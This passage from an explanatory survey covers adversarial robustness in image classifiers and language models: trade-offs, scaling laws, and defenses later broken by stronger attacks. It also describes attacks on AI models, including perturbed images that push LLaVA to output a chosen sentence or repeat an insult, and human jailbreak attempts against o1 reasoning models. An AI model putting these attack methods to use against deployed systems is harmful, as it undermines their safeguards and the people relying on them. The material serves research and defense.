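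The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. When Tsipras's group trained on very few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. With more images, ordinary training gave higher clean accuracy. Extra unlabelled images may also help. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinarily trained network to label them, then trains a second network to match those labels on unaltered images and to keep its answers stable under attack.

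The RobustBench record is good evidence that a gain in robust accuracy doesn't require a fixed loss in clean accuracy. Between 2018 and 2024, robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points while clean accuracy rose by 6.5. However, the TRADES results show a clear trade-off between the two when the network and training images stay the same.

Combining two networks can also recover some clean accuracy. One RobustBench entry mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, and has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is higher than the 94.78% of the leaderboard's ordinary network, partly because it uses a different ordinary network.

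### How much accuracy do robust networks lose?

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones. The table gives averages, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
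| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy models lose when trained for robustness, because the best ordinary models often have different designs and may have trained on far more data. Even so, about half of these matches use a similar architecture, not the same one. With exact matches only, the average gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 13.96 points, while the gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 grows slightly to 7.92.

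Differences in training also affect the comparison. Bunzel uses a clean accuracy of 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but the one on RobustBench has only 94.78%. Many robust networks were also trained on millions of extra or synthetic images, so the loss of clean accuracy from robust training probably looks smaller than it would with equal data.

The averages include many old networks, and recent ones lose less clean accuracy. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard has 92.16% clean accuracy, 3.84 points below Bunzel's figure for an ordinary one. Croce and colleagues show that robust networks can also do much worse than ordinary ones on foggy images, a drop that clean accuracy doesn't measure.

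### Adversarial training for image-text models

Training an image-text model such as CLIP already takes a lot of compute, so researchers first tried to make finished models robust with a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet, as in TeCoA and FARE. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead used adversarial training from the start, on a very large collection of web images and captions.

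The new model, ΔCLIP, learned CLIP's usual task of matching images with captions, but an attack altered the images during training so that they would match the wrong captions. To save computation, the first and longest stage used small 112 × 112 images and only two attack steps, for about 5.12 billion samples. Two shorter stages followed with larger images and more attack steps. Training took about a week in total on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

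The researchers then tested the models on several datasets by matching each picture with the names of the possible classes. The attacks had a budget of 4/255.

| Model | ImageNet, clean / attacked | Car models, clean / attacked | Satellite images, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% | 61.4% / 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% / 42.5% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 22.5% / 6.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% / 35.4% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 18.2% / 11.1% |
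| ΔCLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 91.7% / 88.0% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

TeCoA and FARE were reasonably robust on ImageNet, which they were trained on, but little of that robustness carried over to pictures of cars. ΔCLIP's robustness did carry over. Its 60.0% on ImageNet is close to the 62.12% of the best classifier in Bunzel's comparison, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because ΔCLIP was tested on 1,000 images with only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The results on satellite images show that even training on a huge variety of pictures leaves large gaps in robustness.

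ΔCLIP is also larger than the other networks in the table and was trained on different images and captions, so we can't attribute all of its advantage to starting adversarial training earlier. Comparing it with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, would show how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

The researchers also put ΔCLIP into LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures by passing CLIP's representation to a language model. At 4/255, accuracy on a standard set of questions was 59.6%, compared with 0.3% when LLaVA used an ordinary CLIP. At 8/255 it was 41.1%. A second round of adversarial training, on the complete model, raised the 8/255 figure to 52.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 74.8% to 69.5%. The same training failed completely when LLaVA started from an ordinary CLIP.

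Finally, they tried to make the models produce a specific sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. With a budget of 16/255, the attack always succeeded on the ordinary LLaVA but only 3.3% of the time on the most robust version. The altered pictures for the robust models also looked different, and some contained visible fragments of the target sentence.

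## Would more data, larger networks or more computation remove them?

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks have come from adversarial training with more and more images and parameters, and there are some theoretical reasons to expect further scaling to help. But measurements suggest that with current methods it would help far too slowly to remove the remaining errors, and that a perfect score on the benchmark is neither possible nor desirable.

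### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, describe a task that a classifier can learn accurately from one example but needs many more to learn robustly. Each input has d numbers, and each number is +1 or −1 plus random noise with mean zero. The signs follow a fixed pattern in one class and the reverse pattern in the other.

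Suppose d = 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use its single training example as its weights, so that each weight is the correct +1 or −1 plus noise. On a new input, the noise in the weights mostly cancels, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can move each number in the input in whichever direction lowers the score, so the noise no longer cancels. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 40,700, so moving every number by 0.5 lowers the score by about 20,300. The average score without an attack is only 10,000, so the classifier is now almost always wrong.

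Averaging ten examples makes the weights less noisy. The same attack then lowers the score by about 7,500, and the classifier is still right more than 99% of the time.

To resist the attack, a learner has to reduce the noise in each weight to roughly the size of the signal. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so this takes about σ² examples, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. One example is enough for good accuracy on unaltered inputs as long as σ is at most a constant times d^¼. When σ is at that limit, robustness takes on the order of √d examples. Schmidt's group prove that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, ignoring a constant, any algorithm does little better than guessing under attack. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55.

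The gap depends on the data as well as the dimension. In another task, every number in the input is +1 or −1, and linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 undoes any small perturbation and needs no extra examples. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why networks became robust on them much sooner than on CIFAR-10.

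Schmidt and colleagues also found direct evidence that CIFAR-10 has too few images for robustness to carry over to new ones. Their adversarially trained network was large enough to classify almost every training image correctly under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) shows that in some simple settings, more data can lower an adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

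### How many parameters a smooth fit requires

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a similar result about the size of a network. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of distance moved. A large constant means that a tiny perturbation can change the answer somewhere. If a function with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

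√(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits the noise.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random and a fixed function has Lipschitz constant L. When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function is close to its average almost everywhere, so it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

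CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each. About 50,000 parameters could be enough to fit the labels, but the fitted function's Lipschitz constant would then be at least about 55. To keep the constant near 1, the network would need about 50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 154 million parameters.

This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The labels contain real noise, and the network fits it. Training that stops earlier can avoid the bound.
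- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't extremely large.
- The images satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of them stays close to its average. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, obtains the same bound from a weaker form of this assumption, provided there are enough examples for the size of the network.

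It is also unclear which dimension to use. Bubeck and Sellke hope the law holds when the dimension is the number of directions in which images actually vary. If that is about 20, as Salvatore's group estimated for photographs of one class, the requirement falls from 154 million parameters to one million, which nearly every modern network exceeds. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke speculated that robust networks might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion.

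*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a bound that holds however the images are distributed. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters and grows only as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is almost uninformative. Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robustness on new images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to such robustness for arbitrary data, but its general bound is again of order n^(1/d).

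Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness, either. A network could meet the bound by storing every training image and placing a smooth bump around each, but it would be useless for recognising new photographs. Peter cites work on a simplified kind of network, whose hidden features are random and fixed, that stays fragile however large it gets. The CIFAR-10 record holder has 366 million parameters, more than twice the 154 million in the calculation, and still fails on about a quarter of attacked images.

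### When a robust classifier exists but is too hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, argue that the obstacle may be computation rather than data. They show that if a list of candidates contains a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Schmidt's task has about 2^d candidates, so about d examples are enough. But the method tests every candidate, which is impossible for a list that long.

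They then construct a task that is easy to learn accurately. A modest number of examples contains enough information to learn it robustly, but a large class of algorithms would need exponentially many steps to do so. These algorithms use the data only through averages, as gradient descent essentially does.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a later version that is easier to picture. Inputs in one class are random bits, and inputs in the other come from a generator whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. Each input also includes one extra number that reveals its class, so a classifier can be accurate by reading only that number. An attacker can make the number useless by changing it slightly. Someone with the key could still classify the inputs robustly, but learning to do so without the key would violate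 a standard cryptographic assumption.

Photographs don't contain encrypted labels, so this proves only that such tasks can exist. Human vision is evidence that a robust image classifier can run quickly, but it evolved over a very long time, so it isn't evidence that an algorithm can find one quickly from labelled pictures.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much scale helps in practice. They trained networks of between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images each, and fitted the loss with

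L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The loss covers both unaltered and attacked images. For synthetic images of perfect quality, the fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

Because the exponents are small, reducing either term takes a large increase in scale. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Computation grows with the product of parameters and images, so halving both terms takes roughly 370 times as much computation.

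The group used the law to choose better training settings, which meant a smaller network and more images at the previous record holder's computing budget. The resulting network, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, beating the old record of 70.69% from a network with 267 million. With a larger budget, they trained the current record holder.

They fitted a straight line to their results to predict accuracy, which is approximately 1.26 − 0.75L. With L = 0.48, accuracy levels off at about 90%. They estimate that getting close to this would take 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 700 million times the computation used for the record network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

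Both numbers are large extrapolations. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is more than a billion times the computation of any run used to fit the law, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. A different formula fitted to the same data gives E = 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. Scaling the current method would be impractical even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, so that general conclusion is much more reliable than either figure.

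Scaling has helped more on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is smaller. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, cite AdvXL, a network with about a billion parameters and five billion training examples. It has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, well above the best network in Bunzel's comparison.

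### Attacks that change the right answer

The 90% ceiling could be a flaw in the scaling law, so Bartoldson's group examined the attacked images. Three members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network had misclassified. If people would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack had added something that looked like an object of another class. In the rest, people couldn't make out any object clearly.

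These figures are rough. All three people worked on the project, and they also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of the images, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. The close match with the scaling law's ceiling may be partly a coincidence, because the human figure depends on which network the attack was designed to fool.

The study still exposes a problem with the benchmark, which assumes that no change within 8/255 alters the true class. This seems to hold for attacks on ordinary networks, whose perturbations look like faint noise. But a robust network responds to patterns that people also use, so an attack on it has to change those patterns, and in a 32 × 32 picture, changing each colour value by up to eight levels is sometimes enough to alter the true class. The earlier argument that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier must exist relied on the same assumption, so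 it now needs a smaller limit on perturbations or a few exceptions.

A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target, because a network would have to answer "horse" for a picture in which people no longer see a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images, which raises the record network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. The gap is still 17 points, so invalid images explain only part of the network's failures. Removing a fixed list of images also wouldn't work for long, because attacks on the next network would make different images invalid.

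### More images or better images?

The quality of the training images limits how much adding more of them can improve accuracy under attack. Bartoldson's group measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images. A perfect match has an FID of zero. Their fitted law implies that even with unlimited images and parameters, accuracy under attack would level off at about 84% with their best image generator (an FID of 1.65) and 76% with a weaker one (6.79).

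Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 36 existing vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks' average success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When the researchers separated the two effects, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for ten times as many parameters.

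The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on carefully selected images without labels. Attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. The SigLIP models came close, but had trained on about 155 times as much data from the web. Most CLIP models, also trained on web images, did worse than the amount of data they trained on would suggest.

The researchers conclude that data curation matters more than volume. Their results are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of curation, because DINOv2 also differs from the other models in training method and architecture. They also say that raw scale matters less than data quality, architecture and training objective, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect they found for model size.

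Their attacks were also quite different from those in the CIFAR-10 studies. Some covered pictures with geometric patterns, changed colours or added blur, and others used artistic versions of objects. The attacks had no limit on the size of the change and did not use gradients. A model can cope well with all of them and still fail against small, carefully chosen perturbations, to which ordinary CLIP has no robustness.

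### Does scale favour attackers or defenders of language models?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran one of the broadest tests on text in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text, for example as spam, and attacked them by adding short strings that didn't change the correct answer.

Size alone didn't reliably protect the models. On film reviews, the median success rate of one attack fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to less than 20% on a model with 12 billion parameters. On spam, making a model more than 50 times larger made it easier to attack. Two later papers also found inconsistent effects. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that score the quality of answers, and the one with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust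 than those with 1 and 8 billion. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger chat models took more resources to attack, but their robustness didn't increase to the same degree.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation because each example took more to process.

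Howe's group then compared how much computation attackers and defenders needed. For any one model, the attacker had the advantage, because if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by using less than twice as much as before. But larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if this continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. No model they tested had reached that point.

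*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed their data with a preregistered method. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computation for its defence, while its original training would need about ten times as much on the same data. The result is encouraging for defenders, but it assumes that the attack stays the same as models grow.

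### More computation while answering

A defender can also spend more computation each time a model answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more computation for reasoning, without any adversarial training for the tasks tested. When the right answer was unambiguous, as in arithmetic problems with misleading instructions inserted, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as computation increased. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest computation setting and 22.6 at the highest, although the three intermediate settings hardly differed.

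Longer reasoning didn't help much when it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules, because attackers could find wordings that made a harmful request look acceptable. The benefit may also depend on hiding the reasoning from the attacker. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust if the attacker could see the reasoning.

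Images were harder to defend. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. They propose that reasoning helps only if the model can already represent the attacked image reasonably well.

They tested this on three versions of LLaVA with different amounts of adversarial training. An attacker altered each image to make the model repeat an insult written in the image, and they added an instruction to ignore any text in it. After 300 steps, the instruction had raised the attacker's loss on the most robust version from 12.4 to 21.1, so the attack was much further from succeeding. The instruction made almost no difference on the moderately robust version, and the attack on the ordinary version still succeeded.

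The group found the same pattern in a larger model that reasons before answering. Extra reasoning did little to improve its accuracy on attacked images until the group gave its image encoder a short round of adversarial training. In these experiments, extra computation when answering added to the robustness from adversarial training but couldn't replace it.

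## Can a different architecture or way of learning features avoid them?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, so researchers have looked for network designs and learning methods that resist attacks without it. Many seemed to work in their inventors' tests, but most of the robustness disappeared when other researchers tried stronger attacks. Some designs make adversarial training work slightly better.

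### Keeping only the strongest responses

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, tried to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than remove them. Each layer of their network keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the most robust version, k is a tenth of the layer's size.

Suppose a layer passes on only its two largest values. If it produces 9, 4.01 and 4, it passes on the 9 and the 4.01. A tiny change to the image can reverse the order of the last two values, which switches one unit off and another on, so the network's output jumps. In a wide layer, these jumps lie so close together that almost any small step from an image crosses one, so the gradient at the image poorly predicts the output a short distance away. The network can still learn, because a small change to the weights rarely changes which units are active.

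Xiao and colleagues reported that, with ordinary training, a ResNet-18 of this kind kept 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 0% for the usual design. With adversarial training, the two designs kept 50.7% and 43.6%, respectively. They argued that an attacker could not replace the network with a smooth approximation, because the errors would build up from layer to layer.

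Tramèr and colleagues attacked the network without needing an approximation. The loss around an image forms plateaus with sudden jumps between them, but the plateaus still follow an overall slope, which they estimated by averaging the gradients at 20,000 random points around the image. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, so the new design had undone nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. This probably happened because the attacks used in training kept failing, so the network never learned to resist successful ones.

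RobustBench lists another network of this kind with a robust accuracy of 7.40%. AutoAttack alone gave 18.50%, and part of the drop came from restarting its gradient-free random search 30 times.

### Moving the classes apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blamed adversarial examples on classes lying too close together in the network's representations. They gave each class a learned centre at several layers. Their training loss pulls each image's representation towards its own class's centre and pushes it away from the other centres. It also pushes the centres apart.

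In *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar method called ClusTR. They trained a network in the ordinary way, removed its last layer, and continued training so that each class formed two tight clusters. The network then labels an image by the clusters nearest to the image's representation.

The first reports were impressive. On CIFAR-10, Mustafa's group measured 27.2% accuracy under PGD without adversarial training and 46.7% with it. ClusTR scored 47.76% after training only on unaltered images, and 74.04% with a low-compute form of adversarial training that uses one attack step. A score of 74.04% would still be the highest on RobustBench, but RobustBench lists ClusTR at 0.00% and a network with separated classes at 0.28%.

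Both groups had tried to adapt their attacks to their own defenses. When Mustafa and colleagues attacked the loss they had used for training, accuracy fell by only about two points. They also found none of the usual signs of gradient masking, so their network shows why Popovic and colleagues warn against relying on such checks. Alfarra and colleagues measured 66.52% accuracy under an attack on their own clustering loss, but they did not claim robustness beyond the attacks they had tried.

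Their own theorem helps to explain why separating the classes may not be enough. Suppose there are two classes with centres μ₁ and μ₂, and an image x of the first class has the representation f(x). The classifier's answer can't change as long as the ℓ2 size of the perturbation is less than

( ‖f(x) − μ₂‖² − ‖f(x) − μ₁‖² ) / ( 2L ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖ ),

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. If the representation lies exactly at its own centre and the other centre is 10 away, this distance is 5/L. Multiplying every representation by ten moves the centres to 100 apart, but it also makes L ten times as large, so the guaranteed distance stays the same. Greater separation helps only if the network doesn't become correspondingly more sensitive to its input, and neither group's training loss prevents that. Networks designed to keep L small are a separate approach.

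Tramèr's group also defeated a defence that uses fixed class centres. The model's highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which made cross-entropy a poor loss for guiding an attack. When the group instead altered inputs to move their representations directly towards each wrong class's centre, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

Clustering may still help when added to adversarial training. One RobustBench network that combines the two has a robust accuracy of 47.41%, compared with 44.04% for the network from Mądry's group, which has the same architecture.

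### Adding a component to a robust network

Other researchers start with an adversarially trained network and add a component meant to absorb small disturbances. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduces an operation that replaces a feature's value with that feature's average when the two are close. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the operation covers values within 0.05 of it, every value from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes 0.5. Changes an attacker makes within that range then have no effect, while larger differences between images are preserved.

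Another design adds a block in which the representation changes according to a differential equation. The equation has stable resting points, so a small disturbance should die away.

RobustBench lists the networks both with and without these components:

| Component added | Robust accuracy without it | AutoAttack score with it | Best known robust accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
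| MeanSparse, on a modified WideResNet | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation block, on a WideResNet | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The apparent gains from the differential-equation block and MeanSparse both disappeared under better attacks. MeanSparse masks the gradient because its output is constant inside the band, so the evaluators computed the gradient as if the component were absent.

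### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The vision transformer architecture alone gives little protection. The ordinarily trained transformers with a narrow final layer kept less than 14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even against perturbations of 2/255, although transformers relate patches from anywhere in a picture and so might be expected to depend less on fragile local details than convolutional networks do.

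Comparing transformers with convolutional networks is fairer when both get adversarial training. WideResNets, a type of convolutional network, have long led on CIFAR-10. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues suspected that transformers had done worse because they overfit small datasets. They used TRADES, an adversarial training method, to train transformers on CIFAR-10 and the same 50 million synthetic images used to train a record-setting WideResNet.

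| Network | Training epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Modified WideResNet | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Base transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large transformer | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base transformer | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large transformer | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With equally long training, the base transformer beat the standard WideResNet by 0.62 percentage points (62 of the 10,000 test images), with about a third as many parameters. Part of the lead came from settings chosen for the transformer. When the transformer used the WideResNet's values for the two main settings, the lead was 0.38 points.

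The two architectures also used different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. Transformers trained badly with the WideResNet's usual optimiser. Giving a smaller WideResNet the transformer's optimiser raised its robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the optimiser alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The training images affected robustness far more than the architecture did. The base transformer scored 56.85% under 40 steps of PGD when trained without synthetic images, and 73.77% when nine-tenths of its training images were synthetic.

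The large transformer scored 74.97%, higher than the 73.71% of the best network on RobustBench, which had not listed the transformer by April 2026. It trained for five times as many epochs as the WideResNets in the table. The result is evidence that transformers can make good use of adversarial training and plenty of data, but it doesn't suggest that they can do without either.

### Features learned without labels

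Contrastive learning and other methods that need no class labels might avoid some of the shortcuts that labels encourage. Adversarial examples made for supervised networks transfer poorly to contrastive ones, but this shows only that the two kinds of network have different weaknesses. Ordinary CLIP, which also learns contrastively, has 0% accuracy on ImageNet under attack. RobustBench includes an ensemble that was pretrained without labels and has 51.56% robust accuracy, but that accuracy also depends on adversarial training.

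### Classifiers that must account for the whole image

An ordinary classifier can use any pattern that separates the classes and ignore everything else. A generative classifier instead learns how probable an image x is for each class y, written p(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y).

An attacker who wants such a classifier to classify a cat as a dog has to make the whole picture more probable as a dog than as a cat. This should make a few fragile details harder to exploit, especially if feature compression is part of the problem.

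Tramèr and colleagues examined a generative classifier from 2019. For each class, it encodes the image as a short list of random numbers, then uses the list both to reconstruct the image and to predict the label. It repeats this for ten random lists and combines their scores. Each score is

−(reconstruction error) − (label error) + (log prior) − (log posterior).

The last two terms compare how probable the random list is before and after the image is known. The reconstruction error should make the classifier account for the whole picture.

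Tramèr's group compared the four terms and found that only the label error differed much between classes. The classifier was therefore relying mostly on its label predictor, which does not have to account for the rest of the image. A PGD attack on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 version had a second weakness because it modelled features from an ordinary VGG network instead of pixels. An attacker could change an image until its VGG features matched those of a picture from another class. This attack succeeded every time and also got past a detector meant to reject unusual outputs. A generative model built on fragile features is still fragile, even if it models those features well.

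Random sampling also made the original tests hard to interpret. The classifier sometimes changed its answer when given the same unaltered digit several times, with an error rate of 5% to 10%. An attacker could therefore succeed just by submitting the same image repeatedly.

These results are strong evidence against this design but weaker evidence against generative classification in general. Tramèr's group left open whether similar attacks would work on other generative classifiers. They also tested a design with a separate detector for each class. Each detector learns to give high scores to unaltered images of its class and low scores to attacked images of other classes. A better attack reduced the design's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of full adversarial training. They doubted that further attacks would reduce it much more, because the design was simple and extra attack steps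 made little difference. This design held up better than the first, but it also used a form of adversarial training.

### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Purification defences keep an ordinary classifier but try to remove the perturbation from the input before classifying it. They replace the input with a similar image that has high probability under a generative model of natural images.

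Two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018 worked this way. One kept 9% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without added adversarial training. The other kept 55% on handwritten digits, but mainly because its image generator was imperfect. If the generator were perfect, an attacker could restrict the search to images it can produce, which the purifier would leave unchanged and the classifier would still get wrong. Purification can work only if the classifier makes no errors on nearby images that the generative model accepts as natural.

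Newer purifiers use diffusion models. They add enough random noise to the input to obscure the perturbation, use the diffusion model to remove the noise over many steps, and pass the result to the classifier. The random changes to the input and the very long chain of computation are both known causes of gradient masking.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviews a 2025 re-evaluation by Kassis and colleagues of defences that purify images with a diffusion model. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly and had often purified each attacked image only once. When Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and used enough random draws, the apparent robustness collapsed. Talluri reports that a second group independently confirmed this, but gives no accuracy figures to show how much robustness remained.

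Testing each image once can make a randomized defence look much safer than it is. If an altered image fools the classifier in 5% of random draws, a single test will usually count it as a failed attack, but an attacker who submits it 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A majority vote over many draws would prevent this attack, but not one that works on most draws. Kassis's group defeated majority voting too.

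Diffusion models have been more useful for producing synthetic training images. Networks trained on these images don't need a diffusion model to classify new ones.

### Combining several views of an image

Ensembles combine the answers of several classifiers, in the hope that an attacker can't fool enough of them at once. In one design that Tramèr and colleagues tested, each network learned a different way to split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The pattern of answers identified the class even if some networks were wrong. The paper that proposed this design reported 57% accuracy under attack. But the defence calculated its final scores in a numerically unstable way that made its gradients unreliable, and an attack that skipped this step reduced accuracy to less than 5%.

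In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a more elaborate version, partly inspired by human vision. Our eyes constantly make small movements, so we see an object as a stream of slightly different images, while most classifiers receive a single fixed image. Their network receives four copies of each CIFAR-10 image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4. It adds noise to each copy and randomly changes its position, contrast and colour.

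They also noticed that fooling a network's final layer often leaves earlier layers unaffected. When the network classified an altered image of a dog as a car, classifiers attached to its intermediate layers mostly still classified it as a dog. They therefore combined the layers' predictions using a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer.

Suppose an attack has fooled one of three layers. The three layers' scores are 2, 5 and 6 for "dog" and 50, 1 and 1 for "car". A simple average favours "car" by 17.3 to 4.3. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which gives −48, 0 and 0 for "dog" and 0, −4 and −5 for "car". It then subtracts each class's highest score, which changes nothing here, and takes the middle score for each class, so "dog" wins by 0 to −4. When CrossMax combines the intermediate layers of one network, it takes the score at a fixed rank, such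 as the third-highest, instead of the middle one.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, their network reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding a little adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%. They also found that attacks on the network produced changes people could recognise, which supported their hypothesis that a model will be robust if attacks on it produce such changes.

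In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network with the published code and strengthened their attack in stages. They used 100 test images and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
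| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more computation and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The large drop in the fourth row is good evidence that CrossMax had been masking gradients. The researchers replaced CrossMax with a simple average, which made the network easier to attack, and then tested the resulting adversarial images on the original network. If CrossMax had provided most of the robustness, these images should have fooled the original network much less often.

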